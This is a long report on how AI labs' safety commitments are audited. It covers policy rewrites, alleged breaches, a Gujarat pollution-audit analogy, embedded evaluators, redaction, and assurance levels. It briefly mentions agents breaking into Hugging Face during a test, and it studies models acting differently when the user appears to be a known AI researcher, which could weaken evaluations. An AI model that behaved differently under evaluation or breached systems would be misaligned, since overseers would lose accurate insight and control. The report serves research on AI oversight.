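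xAI also removed the specific capability thresholds that its February draft had contained. Grok 4, which it released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability. Stelling and colleagues note that such changes can reflect learning, or leave internal practice untouched, but neither company gave a clear justification that would let outsiders judge. Revisions can strengthen a framework too. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models used in-house.

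The best-known revision is to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that this policy specified the safeguards that would keep risk acceptable at each level of capability. Under the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause even if other companies didn't.

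Anthropic (2026) explained that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the result was still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

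The other two reasons were external. The federal government had moved slowly on AI safety and was putting competitiveness first. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a judgment by RAND, a research organisation, that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made its higher safety levels easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. According to Semafor, an executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

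The new policy replaces the commitment to pause with a distinction between what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades itself on them. It reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. An edit in April made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, as it would be without any policy.

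The argument from ambiguity is the least convincing of the three. Anthropic says that when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution. It could in principle pause for the same reason. But a pause would put it at a greater competitive disadvantage than adding safeguards does, so the argument from ambiguity depends on the argument from competition.

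thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think the rewrite amounts to breaking its commitments. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a "living document", and it did explain the change in public, which Stelling and colleagues contrast favourably with the unexplained revisions elsewhere. It also made the change, in its own words, "before we reach these higher levels", so a compliance auditor would have found no breach. A lab can therefore pass every audit while the text asks less of it each year.

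The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a lasting replacement.

### Breaches, admitted and alleged

Anthropic's (2026) online version history includes a rare list of admitted breaches. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, the company reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most.

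These lapses would have been very hard to detect from outside, and they show that a lab can fall short of its own policy without creating much danger. In response to the late evaluations, Anthropic clarified the rule and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, on the grounds that rushed tests are worse. That may well be right, but the same delay would no longer be a breach under the new rule.

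The allegations from 2026 are more serious. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it argues that companies tend to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards at this rating against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for models that combine high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It also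 conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model, so the public learned of that interpretation at the same time as OpenAI applied it.

The other dispute concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to show how it meets its legal duties, including those under California's SB 53. The framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it would assign each new model a tier from one to three for each of these dangers. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and the published safety documents for all three contain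 no tiers. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times this year.

OpenAI told Forlini that it is "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project replies that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, one of the four dangers in the new one. The tiers are missing from the published documents. An auditor with access could find out whether staff assigned them in an unpublished document, which would show whether OpenAI failed to assess a danger or only failed to publish the assessment.

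A list of alleged breaches can't show how often labs keep their commitments, because kept commitments rarely make the news. An if-then commitment also can't be tested until its condition is met. Labs have kept their commitments in several cases. For example, Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, and says it developed better filters to comply with its policy. But that same month, it amended the accompanying security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, a change the company called minor.

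A commitment may also have slowed OpenAI down. Goryachev (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* that the company paused work on Astra, then unreleased, on 7 August 2026 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the top cyber threshold in its framework. OpenAI moved the model into isolated testing, promised outside evaluation, and released it about a month later.

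## Whether auditors report the truth when the audited firm pays

Outsiders who score AI labs' commitments mostly have to trust what the labs publish. An auditor can examine more than the published documents, but that helps the public only if the auditor reports what it finds. Under the Illinois law, the lab will choose its auditor and pay the fee. Nobody has tested how truthfully auditors of AI labs report under that arrangement. The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers arranged for a second team to measure pollution from the same chimneys and drains as the auditors.

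### How factories bought their audits

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied an audit system that Gujarat's High Court introduced in 1996. Every year, each plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the state pollution board.

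The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that skipped their audits.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, complaining that the board never followed up on them.

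### The experiment

The researchers worked with the pollution board on a reformed system and tried it on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They assigned 233 plants at random to the reformed system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 stayed in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
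- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of an average audit and left a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges carried out back-checks. They returned unannounced to a random fifth of the sites and measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew that this could happen.
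- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the auditor's reading $a_p$ for each pollutant $p$, subtracted the back-check reading $b_p$, and divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of the back-checks, a measure of how widely those readings vary:

$$\Delta_p = \frac{a_p - b_p}{\sigma_p}$$

They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

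Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the ordinary system, without warning their auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of those plants were over the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. The colleges found that 59% were.

Most of the auditors' particulate readings were suspiciously close to the limit. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to hide violations would have had no reason to change a very low reading. Many auditors seem to have skipped the measurement and written down a number that would attract no attention.

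| Second-year result | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| All pollutants: average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors working under it still reported too many readings just below the limit.

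More honest firms might have volunteered for the reformed system, so the researchers compared how the same firm reported under each system. They could do this because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems in the second year. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system than at one in the ordinary system. The firms already knew how to audit honestly, and did so more often when the terms changed.

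### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, and the researchers detected no clear change in air pollution.

The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a history of violations.

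The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above it. The board was also most likely to punish those plants. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Truthful audits reduced pollution where a regulator was already willing to shut plants down, and mainly at the plants it was likely to shut.

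### Why auditors shade their reports without a bribe

Suppose an auditor expects a plant to fail. If it reports the failure, the plant is more likely to hire someone else next year. Call the added chance of losing the client $q$ and the future fees at stake $F$. The auditor can also save the cost of measuring properly, $c$, by making up a passing number. Against this, someone may catch the false report, with probability $d$, and the auditor would then lose $L$ in penalties or future work. Inventing the number pays when

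$$qF + c > dL$$

An auditor can have reason to file a false report even if nobody offers money or asks for a favour. In Gujarat's ordinary system, $d$ was close to zero because the board hardly examined the reports. The inequality also explains the false readings at clean plants. A clean plant has no reason to sack an honest auditor, so $qF$ is zero, but the auditor still saves $c$.

Competition makes the problem worse. An auditor who takes measurements has to charge more than one who doesn't, and a plant that only wants a passing report will choose the cheaper one. A reputation for leniency therefore brings in business. Some accounting researchers cited by Duflo and colleagues add that auditors who become closely involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome much of the bias, at least when the auditor's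 job is to read an instrument.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most because the researchers introduced the first three parts together. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and they also expected the parts to depend on one another, as the inequality suggests. Random assignment and central payment bring $q$ close to zero, but an auditor could still collect the fee and save $c$. Back-checks raise $d$, but if the plant chose its auditor, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

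Some weaker evidence bears on two parts of the reform, pay for accuracy and back-checks. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This is a comparison over time, so something else could have caused the rise. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at an ordinary plant also became more accurate at ordinary plants, probably because they realised that back-checks could happen there too.

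### Who pays for checks on AI models

An auditor could usually favor an AI lab without inventing numbers, by interpreting a vague commitment generously or deciding that a skipped test was not a "material" deviation. These judgments are easier to defend than a false smoke reading, so $d$ may be lower than it was in Gujarat.

AI companies do most of their model testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified who carried out each evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, and who funds those evaluators. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. Outsiders carried out the rest, and the same few organisations worked with several developers. Some of these organisations receive money from developers they help to evaluate. The study covers tests of models, not audits of whether companies keep their commitments, and it can only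 count disclosed funding.

Outside evaluators have different funding arrangements. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said, when it announced this arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, says it takes no funding from frontier labs, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026).

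An evaluator like METR depends on the labs even if it refuses their money, because it needs access to their models and staff, and a lab can withdraw that access. In the inequality, future access replaces future fees. Losing access could matter a great deal to an organisation that exists to study frontier models, while losing one client might barely affect a large consultancy.

### Evaluators inside the company

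Dario Amodei called for teams of outside evaluators in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that these teams work inside every frontier company on an ongoing basis, with employee-like access. They would check commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whatever other companies did.

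Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving this access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation.

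The comparison with banking overlooks that a bank supervisor works for the government and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

Working alongside a company's staff could also make evaluators reluctant to criticise them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and end up criticising people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Informative audits therefore require contact with staff, even though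 that contact could compromise the auditors' independence.

An evaluator who hopes to work for a lab may be reluctant to criticize it. Other professions manage this risk by limiting such moves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. For AI, the paper suggests waiting periods mainly to stop evaluators from taking a lab's secrets to its competitors. A ban on joining competitors would do nothing about evaluators who hope for a job at the lab itself, and California's AB 1405 addresses that risk only while the audit lasts.

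### The right to redact

Embedded evaluators see trade secrets and details that could help attackers, so companies want to remove some material before publication. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company reserving the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial.

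Two METR publications from November show how this works in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

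The other publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that an embedded evaluator can publicly disagree with its host. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic didn't suppress this disagreement about a published commitment. However, this is only one case, from an evaluator under unusual public attention, and METR still agreed with the conclusion that mattered most to the company.

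Readers of a heavily redacted report can't examine the evidence and have to trust the evaluator's judgment, so the evaluator's independence matters more. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control, that companies have only a narrow right to redact, and that evaluators say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. METR's terms meet the last recommendation.

They also mention a more worrying option, an exit clause that lets a company withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. A company could then publish good results and withdraw when they were bad, and the public might never know that an evaluation had taken place. Announcing each evaluation when it starts would make a withdrawal harder to hide.

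### Accusations of bias

Critics have accused METR of bias in opposite directions. Curi reports that some people object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophe. Evaluators with these ties might exaggerate the danger. Others think evaluators are too close to the labs, which could lead them to understate it.

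Some auditors have personal as well as professional ties to the labs. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left for METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that former lab employees are well qualified to evaluate models.

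SE Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

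Neither set of ties proves that METR has reported anything falsely. In Gujarat, back-checks measured the size and direction of the auditors' bias, so nobody had to infer it from their friendships. AI has no comparable measurement, so disputes about evaluators' honesty tend to focus on their friends and funders.

### The Gujarat reform and AI, part by part

| Gujarat reform | AI labs in late 2026 |
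|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Missing: labs choose their evaluators |
| Payment from a central pool | Mostly missing: Anthropic pays Accenture, and Illinois developers will pay their auditors, but METR takes no lab money |
| Random, unannounced back-checks | Missing from the American laws and Anthropic's published arrangements |
| Pay for accuracy | Missing from the same laws and arrangements |

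Illinois bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but this addresses only a small part of the auditor's conflict of interest, because the lab still picks its auditor, as it does under the White House accord.

Anthropic has proposed something closer to the Gujarat system. According to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder, Anthropic's suggested rules would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would prevent companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, a practice called "evaluator shopping". If "no financial ties" rules out an ordinary fee, somebody else would have to pay the evaluator, and the proposal would then cover the first two parts of the reform.

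Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms offered much the same service in the experiment's first year. Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of AI evaluators, many of which specialise in particular risks, so a lottery might send experts in biological weapons to examine a lab's network security. An outside body could instead choose among evaluators with the right expertise and assign them for several years, so they have time to learn how the lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits for this reason.

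They also give a reason AI auditors might report more honestly than Gujarat's did. When only a few auditors serve a market, each has more reputation to lose and so may report honestly even if the client pays. But they add that recent American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight.

### Smoke, danger and the missing instrument

Back-checks are the hardest part of the reform to copy. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same technology and standard procedures, and the law set the particulate limit at 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single pair of readings could differ by chance, but chance couldn't explain why auditors reported lower pollution than back-checkers did across hundreds of readings.

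Evaluators have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. Two honest evaluators can test the same model and reach different conclusions because they used different prompts or scored the model's refusals differently. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be hard without a known correct answer to check their results against. If a lab or regulator paid them for agreeing with each other instead, they might all settle on the same flawed test.

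A model may also behave differently depending on who is testing it. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. The differences were small on average, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious with AI lab employees. Factories can also change their behaviour for an audit. Gujarat's auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for that day. An unannounced back-check largely solves that problem for a factory, but it may not for a model that can recognise a tester.

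Back-checks would work better for audits of commitments, because these audits are partly about plain facts. A second team could check whether the lab ran a promised test before release, whether the misuse filter was switched on, and whether the auditor had read the logs it cited. It could also rerun the original test on a saved copy of the same model. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework does not explicitly commit to having outsiders replicate its evaluations, except as a possible part of deeper assessments that the company chooses to request. A rerun would show whether the first result was reported honestly, even if the test measured the danger poorly.

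## What auditors of AI labs can see and what they check

An honest auditor can still give false reassurance if a lab hires it to answer the wrong question or shows it too little information. In the outside reviews that labs have promised, auditors mostly check whether the company took certain steps. Finding out whether those steps worked takes different evidence, and usually more of it.

### One commitment, audited twice

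The lapses that Anthropic admitted in 2024 included problems with both the timing and the quality of its dangerous-capability tests. One round finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques.

A procedural audit would check whether Anthropic ran its tests on time, which it did not. A substantive audit would check whether the tests could have found a dangerous capability if the model had one. Some of the tests left out techniques such as "best-of-N", in which testers give the model several attempts at a task and count the best one. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten, a tester who gives it a single attempt will probably record a failure, but someone who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success.

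A procedural audit and a substantive audit could reach opposite verdicts. Anthropic says it used the extra three days to improve the tests, so a procedural auditor would criticise a delay that a substantive auditor might welcome. If the company had run weak tests on schedule, the procedural auditor would have had nothing to report. To check Anthropic's view that the missing techniques had probably made little difference, an outside auditor would have had to add them and rerun the tests.

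Audits tend to focus on procedure because auditors need something definite to check. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example in which a company wants its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) to stay accurate after a model's release. They turn this aim into five yes-or-no questions: whether two named people monitor the safety case, whether there is an escalation protocol for incidents, whether there is a system for sorting user feedback, whether staff review the threats every quarter, and whether they meet after each release. A company could answer yes to all five and still have an inaccurate safety case, perhaps because customers have found a use for the model that staff hadn't considered. An auditor would have to test some of the safety case's claims on the model now in use to check whether it is still accurate.

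Another method is to grade the maturity of a company's processes from one to five. Homewood and colleagues apply this scale to a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capability thresholds. Companies often aim for level three, which requires staff to follow a fully described process and managers to use the forecasts. Only level five requires the forecasts to be consistently good.

Procedural audits have advantages besides being easier to check afterwards. Staff may find a specific control easier to follow than a vague promise. A procedural auditor should also notice if a lab skips a promised test, which someone who examines only the finished model might miss.

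### What labs have promised

G42 and Anthropic were early to promise outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks. As of December 2025, G42 promised annual external audits, and Anthropic promised a review roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, keeps that limit in the same wording. The clause doesn't commit the company to publishing the result.

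The current policy also provides for a more substantive check. Outside reviewers may examine Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models, and comment publicly on the reasoning, conclusions and redactions. They receive a nearly unredacted copy and have about 30 days to respond. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve them. Neither the reviewers nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or live with, date or be related to anyone who works there.

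Anthropic has to commission this review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Williams and Freund call this a very high bar. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review. Anthropic says it is working towards making such reviews regular.

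The reviewers address a substantive question, but their evidence is mostly a document that Anthropic wrote. Under its policy, Anthropic promises them the report and some answers to follow-up questions, but not access to the models. They could find a flaw in the company's argument, but they would have trouble detecting an incorrect test result.

### The reviews that exist

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published findings from any outside procedural review, though one may have taken place. Homewood and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry keeps its peer reviews confidential, although a plant may announce that it has had one. An AI lab could do the same, and the public wouldn't learn whether it had kept its commitments.

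Most of the outside reviews that companies and evaluators have published do not check a whole framework, commitment by commitment. Brundage and colleagues list METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, a third-party review of safety work for OpenAI's gpt-oss release, and an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. All three instead concern the risks of particular models.

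Anthropic's 2024 review of itself may still be the closest thing to a published compliance review. Another shortfall the company found shows that compliance can be hard to assess. Anthropic had replaced some placeholder tasks in its tests of model autonomy with tasks it considered better, but its policy could be read as requiring the company to amend the policy first. A strict auditor might call this a breach even if the new tests were an improvement.

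### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor is in their conclusions. An auditor could therefore conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

AAL-1, "limited assurance", takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor sends queries to several versions of the model, can switch off some safety filters, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key people. The auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-1 audit can find obvious dangers and obvious gaps in the paperwork. It can miss abilities that take skill to draw out, differences between written policy and daily practice,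 and any system the company doesn't mention.

An AAL-2 ("moderate assurance") audit takes months at least, and the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It sees samples of training and testing logs, records of the company's computing use, and the full safety case. It interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams, reruns some of the company's tests, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor could then report that it reproduced the company's test results and confirmed that the company followed its own rule for releasing the model. Such an audit would catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not problems outside the sample or a determined effort to hide something.

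At AAL-3, "high assurance", the lead auditor stays for years and may examine any system, process or decision. It has full access to the models, watches major decisions as the company makes them, and uses automated monitoring to spot changes that would invalidate earlier findings. It could account for the company's computing power and conclude that there had been no secret training runs above an agreed size. Someone could still deceive it by compromising the monitoring tools or colluding with other parties. Someone other than the company has to pay the auditor.

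AAL-4, "very high assurance", draws on the verification of arms-control treaties and is designed for a company that may be trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams monitor the company continuously, inspect its facilities without warning, check the hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could confirm that the company was complying with an agreed restriction even if it had tried to evade them, but they could still miss a method of evasion that the designers had not anticipated.

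Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They thought AAL-2 might be ready by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Their rough estimates put an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, and the two higher levels at several million dollars a year. An AAL-2 audit could therefore cost as much as the largest fine Illinois can impose for a first violation.

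The American measures allow for audits at very different levels. An Illinois auditor's right to "all materials reasonably necessary" could support an AAL-2 audit, or a much less thorough one if the auditor stays only two weeks. Stan reports that six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors to "monitor model safety", which could describe an audit at any of the four levels.

### What evaluators miss at each level of access

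Third-party evaluators are also limited by what a lab gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a lab can provide or withhold: access to the model, information about it, and time.

| Access to the model | What evaluators can do | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the product that customers use | Abilities hidden by safeguards, and any danger before release |
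| Black-box | Send queries and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Rare behaviour, hidden triggers, and abilities that need better prompting |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals and the probabilities of different outputs, and train the model further on their own data | Behaviour that shows up only with full access to the model's internals |
| White-box | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings, and test its safety filters separately | Less than at the other levels, though still anything outside the model they were given |

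A little arithmetic shows why black-box testing misses rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous with probability $p$ on each query, the chance that an evaluator sees nothing in $n$ independent queries is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose $p$ is 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 queries, an evaluator still has a 90% chance of not having seen the behaviour, and would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A million similar queries from customers would produce it about 100 times. An evaluator who has grey-box access and knows which output to worry about can look up the probability the model assigns to it, without waiting for it to appear.

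Auditors need information as well as access. A company might give them only yes-or-no statements about its own tests. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator with the full internal reports and transcripts could check such a statement. It could also find out whether the company had tested the model only with safeguards on, which can make a model look less capable than it is.

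The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they rely on existing tools and find the more obvious problems.

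Labs have reasons to limit auditors' access and time. Deeper access could help someone copy a model or learn how to defeat its safeguards, and a long evaluation may test a version that the company changes before release. Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of the security risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled connection.

Even deep access doesn't help much if it covers too little. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a programme of embedded assessments. Six Apollo evaluators were to spend four months inside the company investigating whether its models secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, has since complained that OpenAI limited the whole assessment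 to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

Four months is far longer than most outside evaluators get. But if Meinke is right, Apollo could do excellent work and still know little about OpenAI's other models, or even about the rest of this model's training. Outsiders could judge the dispute more easily if labs and evaluators published the agreed scope before the work began. They can't count on learning it from the final report, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sought control over what outside evaluators publish, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by its new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

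### Models that recognise the examiner

AI evaluators may find it harder to stay anonymous than a food inspector who buys a meal without identifying themselves. Some AI tools automatically give the model the user's email address, and the model's training data may include a good deal about a well-known researcher.

*User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, describes Transluce's August 2026 study of how models respond to different users. The researchers tested Claude with 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

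With well-known AI people, Claude was on average only 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard questions. It also scored other answers about a tenth of a point lower out of ten.

Some individuals made a much bigger difference, especially safety researchers, who were 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points. On borderline requests, which might or might not be harmful, Claude was suspicious of users who appeared to be Askell 7.3 points less often than of ordinary users, and gave them substantive help 8.1 points more often. For Emily Bender, another well-known figure in the AI group, suspicion was 14 points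 higher and substantive help 13 points lower.

An evaluator testing a safeguard could therefore find it weaker or stronger than an ordinary customer would, depending on the evaluator's name. Models other than Claude are also affected. Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, and 22 reported less confidence in their own behaviour with her. The drop was statistically significant in 16.

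Reading the models' written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the problem. In about 14,000 trials with Claude, the reasoning included recognition of the user in under 1% of cases and a reference to being in an evaluation in 1.5%. References to the user were far more common in some older models, such as the Chinese model GLM-4.6, at 64%. They appeared less than 3% of the time in the latest GPT and Claude models, which still behaved differently. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

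The study doesn't show that models hide dangerous abilities from auditors. For instance, the researchers asked Claude how likely it was to solve a hard question, but didn't compare how many such questions it solved for each user. They say the effects they found are not obviously harmful, but worry that they could be precursors of something worse.

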